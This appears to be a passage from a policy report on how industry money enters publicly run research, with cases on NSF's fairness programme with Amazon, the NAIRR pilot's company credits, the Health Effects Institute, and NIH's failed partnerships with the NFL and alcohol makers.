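Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the programme in the journal *Nature* in 2019, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). He accepted that companies should contribute to the debate about AI, but he objected to their power "to frame research on how their systems impact society", in a passage that appears in Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). He pointed to other cases, including Facebook's investment in an AI ethics centre in Munich. He argued that work on fair AI needs public money, peer review and openness to civil society. He also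 wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers in protected databases.

In an emailed reply, NSF repeated that Amazon would not select proposals, that the research would be open and that Amazon's staff could join a project only if the project's researchers agreed. It also argued that companies bring practical problems to universities and help results reach the market sooner.

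The reply addresses interference in individual awards, but Benkler's main point was about which questions researchers ask. On that, NSF said only that many agencies and companies had made fairness a priority, which is some evidence that the subject did not originate with Amazon. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* even presented the framing as an advantage, because companies can apply results faster when researchers use real data and systems. That is true of methods for removing bias from a product, but less so of research on whether anyone should sell the product, the kind of question that Benkler's argument suggests companies would neglect. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, makes a related criticism, that much fairness research treats social problems as ones that technology can solve.

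Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington had a different complaint. He told VentureBeat that the arrangement let Amazon "piggyback" on NSF's peer review, which many researchers regard as the best, and that the company should just give NSF the money. His proposal would have kept the roughly $3.5 million that Amazon seems to have added to the third round but removed the reports, the visits and the second agreement. It would also have left Amazon without its patent licence, and perhaps without its name in the programme's title, so the company might have given less. NSF's later grants for safe AI systems avoided the problem because philanthropies co-funded them and no company was involved.

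### The National AI Research Resource pilot

The second programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, responded to university researchers' shortage of computing. A federal task force had proposed easing the shortage with a shared national resource, and in October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. The pilot opened in January 2024 with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 outside partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*.

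Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) describes three ways to apply. A full request requires a three-page proposal. A start-up request needs only a short description and gets an answer within two weeks, but the pilot caps the amount. In the newest option, a deep partnership, the researcher works closely with one of the contributors, and the suitable project areas vary by partnership.

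Suppose a team wants to measure how often commercial AI models give dangerous advice after a user argues with them. Its three-page proposal names the resources it needs, such as access to OpenAI's models and some cloud computing. At least two reviewers assess the proposal, in a roughly monthly cycle, according to 2026 slides from the Information Sciences Institute, a research centre in California. The pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* promise a decision within three months, citing the large number of requests. The early *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* asked reviewers to judge, among other things, whether a team was ready to start and really needed the computing. Projects were meant to finish within six months.

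Proposals that pass go to a matching committee, which assigns them to resources. Every contributor, including companies, has a committee representative for its own resource. The representative can see the reviews and checks that the project is a good match, according to the copy of the rules on the grant-listing site Granted AI. Committee members sign a confidentiality agreement.

This order gives researchers some protection, because a company cannot rescue a proposal that the reviewers rejected. But a company's representative could call an awkward project a poor match, and that reason might be hard to challenge. The team in the example would have to show its plan to OpenAI before testing OpenAI's models. Researchers can tick a box to keep their proposals from companies, but they may then request only government resources. This option suits researchers who need a supercomputer but not those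 who want to study a commercial model.

### What the companies offered and how much went to safety

NSF lists each partner's offer on its website.

| Company | Offer to the pilot | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | Research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
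| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud computing credits, and access to models | Broad, with tools for fairness, privacy and security |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects | Broad |
| Nvidia | $30 million, of which $24 million is computing | Broad |

OpenAI's $1 million is the only sum on the list that a company reserved for safety research, and it also covers effects on society. It is less than 2 percent of the roughly $57 million in offers with a stated value, and less than a seventh of OpenAI's later grant to the Alignment Project. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety company, tied its offer to climate research.

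Other contributions could also have served safety. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust, and the offers from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services did not bar safety teams from using their credits. At the launch, NSF said the pilot would first support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", along with uses of AI in health care and the environment. The pilot has since supported hundreds of projects, but NSF's list gives no count by subject, so the share that went to safety could be well above 2 percent. A count by subject would be easy for NSF to publish and would be a better measure of safety's share than the dollar figures, which are list prices for very different things.

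### What a donated product is worth

Each dollar of cash from Amazon in the fairness programme was worth a dollar to the researcher who received it, whereas a dollar of credits can be valued in at least three ways: at its list price, at its cost to the company, or at what the researcher would have paid for the same service elsewhere.

Suppose a company gives a research programme $1 million in credits for computing on its chips, at a list price of $4 an hour. The government adds $1 million in cash. The credits cover 250,000 hours, but researchers use only 200,000 before the credits expire. Large customers pay the company $3 an hour, and a rival rents out similar chips for $2. Running a chip that would otherwise stand idle costs the company an extra $0.50 an hour, mostly for electricity.

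| Way of valuing the credits | Per hour | Hours | Total | Company's share of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $4.00 | 250,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% |
| Cost to the company if its chips are sold out | $3.00 | 200,000 | $600,000 | 38% |
| Price of the same hours from the rival | $2.00 | 200,000 | $400,000 | 29% |
| Cost to the company if its chips are idle | $0.50 | 200,000 | $100,000 | 9% |

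A press release would describe the company as an equal partner, though it may have given up as little as a tenth of what the government did. Still, if the chips would otherwise be idle, the company spends $100,000 to provide computing that would cost researchers $400,000, so the credits do four times as much good as $100,000 in cash. If the chips are sold out, the company gives up $600,000 to provide the same $400,000 of computing, and everyone would do better if it sold the hours and donated the proceeds.

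By late 2025, the second case was closer to the truth for the chips in highest demand. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reported that Nvidia's finance chief had said in November that "the clouds are sold out". When capacity is this scarce, a company that offers credits has more reason to serve paying customers before researchers.

Access to a model is harder to value than computing. Many companies rent out chips, but only a few sell access to a given commercial model, and its developer largely controls the price. A developer could double the face value of a gift by doubling its prices. But a researcher looking for faults in that particular model cannot use a cheaper one instead, so the credits may be worth their list price or more to her. The same doubts apply to the credits that Amazon Web Services offered to the Alignment Project.

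Credits can have an advantage over grants because universities usually take part of a grant for overheads. According to the pilot's guidance, overhead rates do not apply to its cloud providers, so the whole amount goes to computing. But researchers in the pilot need another source of money to pay the people who will use the computing.

### When the access ends

Cash is hard to take back from a university, but access to a company's services lasts only as long as the company provides it. Nvidia promised its $30 million over two years, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. A team may spend months adapting its code to one company's cloud and training students to use it. When the credits run out, the easiest option is to start paying for the service. Amazon Web Services' contribution includes working with the pilot to publicise its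 services to researchers. Companies therefore have reason to give credits even if they have no interest in what the research finds.

Other scientists need to be able to repeat safety experiments, but if a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can check results about it. A team that needs more credits also has reason to keep the developer happy. Models that researchers can download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama models, avoid much of this dependence, and Meta offered to support research on them through the pilot.

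NSF could reduce the risk by buying access itself, but it can't match the companies' spending. Ellen Zegura, then leading its computing directorate, said in January 2026 that NSF would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. She wanted to give many researchers access to the level just below, close enough that promising ideas could still move up to the top level.

The pilot has outlasted its planned two years. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn it into a permanent service, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and companies will continue to contribute. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 projects and had over 25 private partners. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give the resource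 a basis in law, which it still lacked in September. NSF's list covers what each company committed during the pilot, but not which commitments will carry over to the new centre.

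## The Health Effects Institute, funded by the US government and carmakers

The Health Effects Institute is a non-profit in Boston that has funded research on air pollution since 1980. Its main sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and vehicle manufacturers. The sponsors have a say in the research topics, but not in which studies the Institute funds or how it reviews the results. In 2000 the Institute published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked air pollution to early death. The reanalysis largely confirmed their findings, which industry groups had challenged. The Institute was still running in late 2026, although the EPA's latest five-year grant was smaller than its 2015 grant.

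### Why the EPA and the carmakers wanted it

In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The EPA and the companies were on bad terms. Dan Greenbaum, who later became president of the Institute, described the research of that period as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding (Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*). Neither side could end the argument with more research of its own, because the EPA was unlikely to believe a carmaker's study that found exhaust harmless, and the companies had reason to distrust an EPA study that found harm.

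The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives discussed an alternative in 1978 and 1979, and the Institute opened in 1980. Archibald Cox, who had been a special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, chaired its board until 2001. The EPA and the companies would each pay about half of its funding, and both stood to benefit from evidence that the EPA would accept and the companies would find hard to dismiss.

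The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, reviewed the Institute six years later. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reports that officials at the EPA and in the industry found the research credible and objective. The EPA also got $2 of research for every federal dollar, but that follows from splitting the cost and doesn't show that the research was good. The EPA considered at least 44 percent of the research highly relevant to current policy questions, so it may have been paying half the cost of a good deal of work it thought less useful, which is a drawback of letting someone else choose the research. GAO suggested more open discussion between the EPA and the Institute and found no reason to stop the funding. The Institute had completed only four of its 49 projects by then, so these judgments rested mostly on unfinished work.

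In 1986, 24 vehicle and engine makers shared the cost with the EPA, and by 2000 there were 28. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. The Institute now also runs an energy programme funded by the EPA, the oil and gas industry and private foundations, and a global programme funded by philanthropies and development agencies.

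### The separation rules

The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the institute's board, none of whom may be affiliated with a sponsor. Each side can presumably block a candidate it considers biased, so a known ally of either has little chance of a seat. The ban does not exclude everyone with an interest in cars. One current director, the planning scholar Catherine Ross, also chairs the board of a motoring club, which is not a sponsor.

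The board appoints two expert committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies, and the Review Committee judges the finished work. In 2025 they had 11 and 9 members respectively, all academics, and nobody sat on both. The Institute publishes the members' names, which UK AISI has not done for the people who assessed the Alignment Project's applications.

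Sponsors' influence is greatest in the choice of topics. Every five years the Institute writes a research plan after consulting its sponsors, other officials and companies, campaign groups and scientists. Sponsors may suggest ideas and comment on draft calls for proposals, but the committees set the final priorities, according to the Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025).

Sponsors have no role in selecting or overseeing studies. Outside experts score the applications, the Research Committee compares the best ones, and the board approves the choice and the process behind it. The committee reads progress reports during each study. If a study involves human subjects or could well affect regulation, independent auditors also check it partway through.

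When a study ends, the researchers must report every analysis they performed. Outside reviewers assess the report, and the Review Committee can ask for changes before approving it for publication. The committee also writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which the Institute publishes with the report. The Review Committee is separate from the people who chose the study and supervised it for years, because they might be inclined to think well of it.

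The Institute publishes all results, whether or not they show harm, and researchers may also publish in journals. It makes the underlying data available as far as confidentiality allows. It never takes a position on policy.

A truck maker that feared research on diesel exhaust could therefore argue, while the Institute was writing its plan, that other topics mattered more, and later object to the wording of a draft call. After that, it could not reject an applicant, stop a study that was going badly for it, or hold back the findings. It could still refuse to fund the next five years, because sponsors use the plan to decide whether to renew their support. The EPA can do the same, and has much more leverage than a single truck maker.

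### The reanalysis of the Harvard and American Cancer Society studies

The rules had their hardest test in the late 1990s, over two studies of fine particles, specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities study of 1993 followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society study of 1995 followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989. Both found higher death rates in more polluted cities, even after allowing for differences such as smoking.

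The Harvard team estimated a relative risk of 1.26 between the dirtiest and cleanest of its cities, so if 100 in every 10,000 people died each year in the cleanest city, about 126 in every 10,000 similar people would have died in the dirtiest. The Cancer Society figure was 1.17, but across a wider range of pollution. For the same increase of 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, death rates were about 13 percent higher in the smaller Harvard study and 7 percent higher in the Cancer Society study.

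In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first national limits on fine particles. Critics argued that the researchers had not properly accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent decades of exposure. Some insisted that the public should be able to see data the government had helped pay for. Others replied that participants had been promised confidentiality and that the data were the researchers' intellectual property.

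#### Who asked for it and who did it

Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to give its team access to their data, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). According to Greenbaum's slides, the EPA, industry and Congress called for it. Both accounts can be true, because those groups could call for a reanalysis but needed the data owners' permission.

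The Institute's board appointed an expert panel led by Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel chose the analysts by competition, and the winning team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, worked from 1998 to 2000. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions early on, so critics could have their objections tested without doing the tests themselves. A special panel of the Review Committee then assessed the results, and the Institute printed that panel's commentary in the same volume as comments by the original researchers.

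#### What it found

Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them made little difference. Using the original data and methods, the team got relative risks of 1.28 for the Harvard study and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, almost the same as the published figures. The team could not audit the Cancer Society's pollution data, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

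Repeating a calculation shows only that the original researchers did it correctly, so the team also tried other assumptions. It did this mostly on the Cancer Society data, because six cities were too few for many of the tests.

| What the team changed | Effect on the link between fine particles and deaths |
|---|---|
| Added exercise, lung function and marital status | No material change |
| Compared people by education | Stronger link for people who had not finished high school |
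| Allowed for falling pollution over the years (Harvard study) | Much weaker, but still statistically significant |
| Added city-level measures such as income and hospital beds | Little change in general, but weaker after adding population change |
| Allowed for similarities between nearby cities | Weaker |
| Added sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning fuels that contain sulfur | Weaker |

The last two rows gave the critics the most support. Cities near each other tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates for many reasons, so 50 neighbouring cities provide less evidence than 50 unrelated ones. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of fine particles. But the review panel warned that the adjustment may have gone too far. Fine particles spread over whole regions, so a method that discounts regional patterns may also discount some of their real effect.

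Krewski's team found that sulfur dioxide was linked to deaths even after allowing for fine particles. The team and the review panel concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. A limit on fine particles alone might therefore miss part of the cause. The panel added that no single study of this kind can establish that pollution causes deaths.

### How each side used the results

Supporters of the standards could now say that a team with full access to the data had confirmed the studies. The Institute wrote in 2025 that the work had strengthened the scientific foundation for understanding fine particles. That is fair, but its short account of the reanalysis, written for the 25th anniversary, does not mention sulfur dioxide or the weaker results for nearby cities.

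Opponents used the same work to argue that the data were poor. The Fox News column *The EPA's Secret Science* pointed out that the exercise data showed no difference in death rates between people who exercised heavily and people who did not exercise. It blamed the Cancer Society's method, in which 70,000 volunteers questioned their friends, family and neighbours and nobody verified the answers.

The objection has some force, since adding exercise data to the analysis cannot show that exercise doesn't matter if the data are bad. But for exercise to explain the result, people in polluted cities would have to exercise less than people elsewhere, and the team's other measures, such as body weight and education, would have to miss the difference. The column's complaint about the volunteers included no evidence of this.

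It also claimed that healthy participants were twice as likely to die early as those who were already ill. This may refer to how strongly pollution affected each group, but Krewski's team found statistically significant differences in that effect only between people with different levels of education.

Ten years after the reanalysis, Arnett (2010), in *The EPA’s Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, still called the links in both studies weak, citing the original relative risks of 1.26 and 1.17. Arnett wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, and argued that the standards cost at least $70 billion a year and brought no health benefit. Something other than pollution, such as an unmeasured difference between cities, can more easily produce a small relative risk than a large one. However, nearly everyone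 breathes outdoor air, so even a small increase in risk would mean many deaths if it is real. The reanalysis made errors in the original work a much less likely explanation, but it could not rule out every unmeasured difference.

It also left the dispute over access partly unsettled. One team had seen the records but the public had not, so anyone who distrusted the Institute's choice of team still had to take its word for the results. This was useful to opponents, as the title of the Fox News column shows.

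The Cancer Society study later grew to 18 years of follow-up, according to DieselNet, an information service on diesel engines. The Institute held a competition to pick three teams to study low levels of pollution among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The teams finished in 2022 and found that the size and shape of the link varied between and within the studies.

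### Doubts about the carmakers' money

People worried about pollution have reason to ask whether carmakers' money makes the Institute's findings too mild. In *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, an interview on the India Environment Portal, the interviewer asked how the Institute avoided bias when industry paid half its costs. The reply was that it took no position on specific policies and tried to talk to all sides. This was a weak answer, because an institute could stay out of politics and still fund only studies that suit its funders. The Institute's rules on selection and review are a better answer.

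The Health Effects Institute has reported findings that carmakers would probably not have published if they controlled the results. In 2010 it reported strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. In 2025 it published research suggesting that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against congestion seemed to have done little.

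It is harder to tell whether sponsors keep topics off the list, because the published plans show only the topics left after consultation. A fair test would also need the topics that sponsors argued against. The Institute wrote that it had broadened its work partly "to respond to sponsor concerns", and its energy programme covers an industry that helps pay for it, though a sponsor's concern can be a good research question.

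The Institute refuses to take positions on policy. Greenbaum explained that once it had backed a policy, people might read its later results as mere support for that policy. This refusal protects the research, but it also means that the Institute does not campaign when a government ignores its findings.

### Government funding in 2025 and 2026

The EPA gave the Institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists the EPA's new grant, which began in September 2025, at $15 million over five years. That is 40 percent less, even before adjusting for inflation. The Institute expects the new grant to support 20 to 40 studies.

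The accounts give a more complicated picture, because the EPA also pays for energy research under separate contracts.

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.30m | $2.22m |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38m | $5.14m |
| Industry contributions | $5.27m | $5.25m |
| Other | $1.01m | $0.64m |
| **Total** | **$12.97m** | **$13.25m** |

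The EPA provided about 56 percent of the institute's total income in the year to June 2025. But if all the industry money went to the main programme, the EPA's share of the combined EPA and industry contributions to that programme fell from 45 to 30 percent. The drop may only reflect a gap between five-year grants. Some of the industry money may have come from oil companies for energy research, which would make the carmakers' share smaller.

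Even so, the new grant averages only $3 million a year. If industry keeps paying $5.25 million, the EPA will provide a little over a third of the total for the main programme. If industry cuts its payments to match the EPA's, the two will provide $6 million a year, compared with $9.6 million in the year to June 2024. The Institute would have to choose between equal funding, which it considers a protection against bias, and a larger budget. It can do little to make up the difference itself, since its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

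Equal funding also protects the research only if the two sponsors want different things. HigherGov lists the grant under three of the EPA's goals, one of which is "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". Agencies often attach a government's current priorities to whatever they fund, so this is weak evidence that the EPA's attitude to the Institute has changed. Under the grant's description, the Research Committee still chooses the studies and the board gives final approval.

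A change in how the EPA uses health research may matter more. In January 2026, the agency announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026). In 2024 it had valued the net benefits of a tighter limit on particles at up to $46 billion by 2032. The EPA cited uncertainty about the values, and a spokesperson said it would still consider health effects. But if the EPA leaves those benefits out of its calculations, better evidence about deaths from pollution will do less to justify a costly rule. The Institute's separation rules keep sponsors from changing its findings but don't require them to act on those findings.

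Congress also cut the EPA's overall budget by nearly 4 percent for 2026. The government had already committed the full $15 million by then, so the cut does not necessarily affect the grant. In November 2026, the Institute was taking applications for a three-year award for early-career researchers and planning its April 2027 annual conference in Denver.

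## Two US medical research partnerships that broke down over industry money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, takes company money through a separate charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The foundation raises the money and passes it on, so donors don't need to deal with the officials who plan the research and choose the researchers. Two partnerships broke down despite this arrangement. The National Football League objected to the team NIH had chosen for a study of brain injury, and NIH paid for the study with its own money. Alcohol companies had agreed to pay most of the cost of a trial of moderate drinking, but NIH cancelled it in 2018 after learning how its own staff had solicited the money.

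### The football league's $30 million

The league pledged the $30 million in 2012 for research on subjects including brain injury. It had a large stake in the subject because thousands of former players were suing it over concussions, and researchers at Boston University had found a degenerative disease, chronic traumatic encephalopathy, in the brains of dead players. Doctors can confirm the disease only after death, and NIH wanted a study to look for signs of it in living people.

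In 2015 the league learned that NIH's reviewers favoured a Boston University team led by Robert Stern, who had criticised the league's handling of concussions. The league's medical advisers took their objections to the foundation and to NIH officials, including Walter Koroshetz, the head of its institute for neurological disorders. They questioned whether Stern was impartial and whether the study was the kind the league had agreed to support. One adviser, Richard Ellenbogen, had been part of a rival application.

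NIH kept to its reviewers' choice and paid the full $16 million from public money over seven years. When ESPN reported in December 2015 that the league had backed out, a league spokesman told Fortune (2015) that the story was "inaccurate". He denied that the league had withdrawn any money and said NIH made all the funding decisions.

The following month, four Democrats in Congress asked whether the league had a veto over NIH's choice of projects (Rep. DeGette's office, *Congressional reps*, 2016). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published his staff's findings in May. The staff concluded that the league had improperly tried to influence the selection of applicants, that NIH had protected its review, and that the foundation had failed to act as an intermediary (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds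 NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH*, 2016). They also rejected the league's argument that the study did not match what it had agreed to fund.

The league rejected the report, saying that it had raised its concerns about the study and possible conflicts of interest through the appropriate channels and that Pallone's staff had not interviewed its doctors. Both sides accepted that the league had objected, but they disagreed about whether it was entitled to. A donor may have fair concerns about a researcher's impartiality, but the league raised its concerns after the scientific review, and one of the people raising them had an interest in a competing bid.

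Only Democratic staff worked on Pallone's report. In September 2016, the committee's Republican leaders asked the health department's inspector general to look into NIH's handling of funding decisions, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *500+ Pages of Documents on NFL Attempts to Influence NIH Funding*. The group had used freedom of information law to obtain the emails between NIH, the foundation and the league, and put them online, so readers could check the Democrats' account against them.

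The rule was that NIH alone chose the projects, and Stern did get his grant. But the league's advisers bypassed the foundation and argued about a particular research team with the officials responsible for the award, before the league had paid for the study. They could not stop the research, but the league's money did not pay for it, which left NIH with $16 million less for everything else. In July 2017, ESPN reported that the agreement would end that summer with more than half of the $30 million unspent, a sum close to the cost of the Boston study. Without the journalists' sources, the public would have known only that NIH had funded a study of brain injury.

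### How NIH staff sought money from alcohol companies

The second partnership began with a good scientific question, whether light drinking protects against heart disease. Many older studies found that light drinkers had less heart disease than non-drinkers, but some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were ill. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to drink or abstain by chance. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial would have compared one drink a day with none in about 7,800 people.

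Officials at the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the NIH institute responsible for the trial, thought it was highly unlikely to go ahead without industry money. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) traces what followed through emails that NIH released. In 2013, two researchers approached Diageo, one of the largest spirits makers, which brought in two trade associations. The International Center for Alcohol Policies, an industry body, then collected questions from other producers. Eleven companies took part in the discussions.

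In June 2013, the alcohol institute's staff wrote in a business plan for the industry that once the results were public, companies could use them to "bolster whatever arguments and claims they choose", according to Rabin's *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*. In 2014, the scientists told executives that the trial "represents a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe", as Begley and Joseph (2018) report in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*.

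NIH forbids its staff to solicit gifts of this kind. According to Connecticut Public (2018), one staff member worried in an email that the institute seemed to be asking the industry for a gift, "which we absolutely cannot do". Another wrote before a meeting that a senior official who would attend "knows NOTHING about the possible funding source" and should probably not be told yet.

The foundation was supposed to keep donors and planners apart, but it did not receive a proposal until 2015, about two years after the first approach to Diageo. According to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*, the scientists' proposal did not mention their earlier meetings with the industry.

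Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard agreed to help pay for the trial. They committed $67.7 million and NIH committed $20 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). The companies' share was 77 percent of the money committed, and about two thirds of the $100 million that most accounts give as the trial's cost.

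### What the companies asked about the design

The companies discussed almost every part of the design before there was a grant to award. Mitchell and colleagues list 14 topics, including the number of participants, the choice of countries, safety monitoring and how the researchers would announce unfavourable results. One executive asked whether a narrower age range would be worthwhile. Carlsberg, a Danish brewer, suggested sites in Russia, China and Denmark, and the trial had a site in Copenhagen.

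Breast cancer came up more than once, because even one drink a day slightly raises the risk. On a December 2014 conference call, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish negative or mixed results. Kenneth Mukamal, who became the trial's lead investigator, said they would, but added, "We are not enrolling people of high risk for breast cancer." He also said that other groups had approached the researchers, some with "very different motives" such as studying alcohol's link to breast cancer.

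These are the design choices that critics and NIH's reviewers said could favour a good result for alcohol, with the best defence of each.

| Design choice | How it could favour alcohol | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol people over 50 at high risk of heart disease | They have more heart attacks to prevent, so a benefit shows up sooner | This is a common way to keep a trial affordable |
| Enrol about 7,800 people | The trial would probably miss a small rise in cancers | A trial large enough to detect it would cost far more |
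| Follow them for only a few years | Cancers grow slowly, and many would appear after the trial | Few funders pay for decades of follow-up |
| Leave heart failure out of the main outcome | Alcohol could cause heart failure without spoiling the main result | Researchers can report heart failure separately |
| Avoid women at high risk of breast cancer | Fewer cancers would appear among the drinkers | Asking these women to drink daily would be unethical |

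Rough arithmetic with invented rates shows why size matters so much. Suppose each half of the trial has 3,900 people, half of them women, and 2 percent of the 1,950 women who abstain develop breast cancer. That makes 39 cases. If a daily drink raises the risk by a tenth, the drinkers have about 43. Chance alone typically makes two such groups differ by about nine cases, so the trial could not reliably detect the true difference of four. Now suppose 10 percent of all the abstainers, or 390 people, have a heart attack or stroke, and a daily drink cuts this risk by 15 percent. The drinkers then have about 58 fewer cases, roughly twice the typical chance difference of 27, so the researchers would have a fair chance of detecting the benefit.

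In February 2015, Mukamal and the institute's staff edited an email to an industry group so that it promised that an important finding "will be showing that moderate drinking is safe". The trial was too small to show this, and in 2016 the scientists told grant reviewers that it was "not powered to identify negative health effects". The problem was the promise to the industry, since there is nothing improper in building a trial around its main question.

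### What the working group found

In early 2018, NIH director Francis Collins ordered two reviews. A working group of his advisory committee published its report in June, and the agency's management office separately reviewed staff conduct. The working group had three main findings (summarised in NIH 2018). The institute's early and frequent contact with companies, many of which later paid, cast doubt on whether the trial was planned impartially. Its staff had given Mukamal an advantage over other applicants and in effect steered the money to him. The trial's design might not detect harms, and the three problems together undermined its credibility.

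The steering happened before anyone could apply, when two or three scientists who later led the trial advised the staff who were writing the official call for applications. The institute also skipped the open meeting of its advisory council at which outsiders could have questioned the plan. Peer reviewers later warned that the industry's involvement could bias the study, but a senior official at the institute told Mukamal's team to ignore those comments, according to Scientific American.

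The management office's preliminary findings were that a small number of employees had broken the rules on soliciting gifts and bypassed standard procedures, according to the NIH statement in DAIC (2018). NIH promised "appropriate personnel actions" without saying what they were. The office's full review was still unpublished in 2020.

Mukamal had told the New York Times that he had "literally no contact with the alcohol industry" while planning the trial, but notes of his conference calls contradict this. After the report came out, he said he and his colleagues stood fully behind the trial's scientific integrity. His hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said it took the findings very seriously.

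Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and companies produced the biased design together. The evidence of contact is overwhelming, but there is less evidence that companies changed the design, because the emails show more clearly what executives asked about than what anyone changed as a result. The officials and scientists seem to have expected a favourable result from the start, so a donor with no stake in alcohol might have received much the same proposal. Such a donor would not have needed reassurance about breast cancer, though, and might have funded a trial that could detect it. On this reading, the companies mainly influenced which trial got the money, and only partly influenced the details of its design.

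The press and the agency's own leadership brought the breach to light. The New York Times had questioned the industry's role in 2017, and in March 2018 it reported on emails and travel vouchers obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials at NIH and the foundation had also raised concerns. The title page of the April 2018 protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (2018), names the alcohol institute as the only funder, and so did the government's register of trials. The foundation's website did name the five companies.

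Enrolment began on 5 February 2018 and stopped on 10 May, with 105 participants. By the time Collins ended the trial in June, it had spent about $15.8 million, $4 million from NIH and the rest from the companies' donations.

The scientific question is still open. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* reached no conclusion with high certainty, and said one was unlikely without a randomised trial. The European Research Council, a public funder, is now paying for a four-year trial of more than 10,000 drinkers in Spain that compares giving up alcohol with drinking moderately, described in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*. The trial will not answer quite the same question, and four years is short for detecting cancers. But its public funding weakens the alcohol institute's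 argument that only the industry could pay for such research.

### How informal contact got round the rules

NIH's reviews found no fault in its written agreement with the foundation over the alcohol trial, but staff and researchers bypassed the arrangement in ways the agreement did not cover.

The simplest safeguard was to act early. The foundation began its checks when the 2015 proposal arrived, after the companies had spent two years hearing about the trial and commenting on it. The Health Effects Institute consults other interested groups along with its sponsors, then keeps sponsors out of the choice of studies.

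A second way was for the staff involved to keep the talks secret from colleagues and the director's office, because any official who knew about them could have reported them. Lawrence Tabak, Collins's deputy, said the secrecy itself made it obvious that staff had crossed the line, according to The Washington Times (2018).

Competition offered no protection either, because the favoured applicants had helped shape the call for applications. Other scientists could apply, and experts reviewed the applications, but a rival team would have had only months to prepare what Mukamal's team had been discussing for years.

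The companies also benefited in ways that no rule on grants would have caught. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the industry body got a list of people attending a scientific symposium, and a trade association brought up a separate grant it disliked, for a study of how privatising alcohol sales affects drinking. An official also said the industry kept pressing the institute about national dietary advice. All of this came from knowing the officials well enough to call them, and none of it required a company to ask for anything improper in the trial itself.

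In December 2018, NIH announced changes aimed at most of these problems. Each of its institutes must present planned calls for applications in open session, and outside scientists may not help write them. NIH makes the final decisions on a trial's design and analysis. The agency will also keep a central record of partnerships that any of its 27 institutes and centres turns down for reasons such as reputation, so that a company cannot approach another one without NIH knowing about the earlier refusal.

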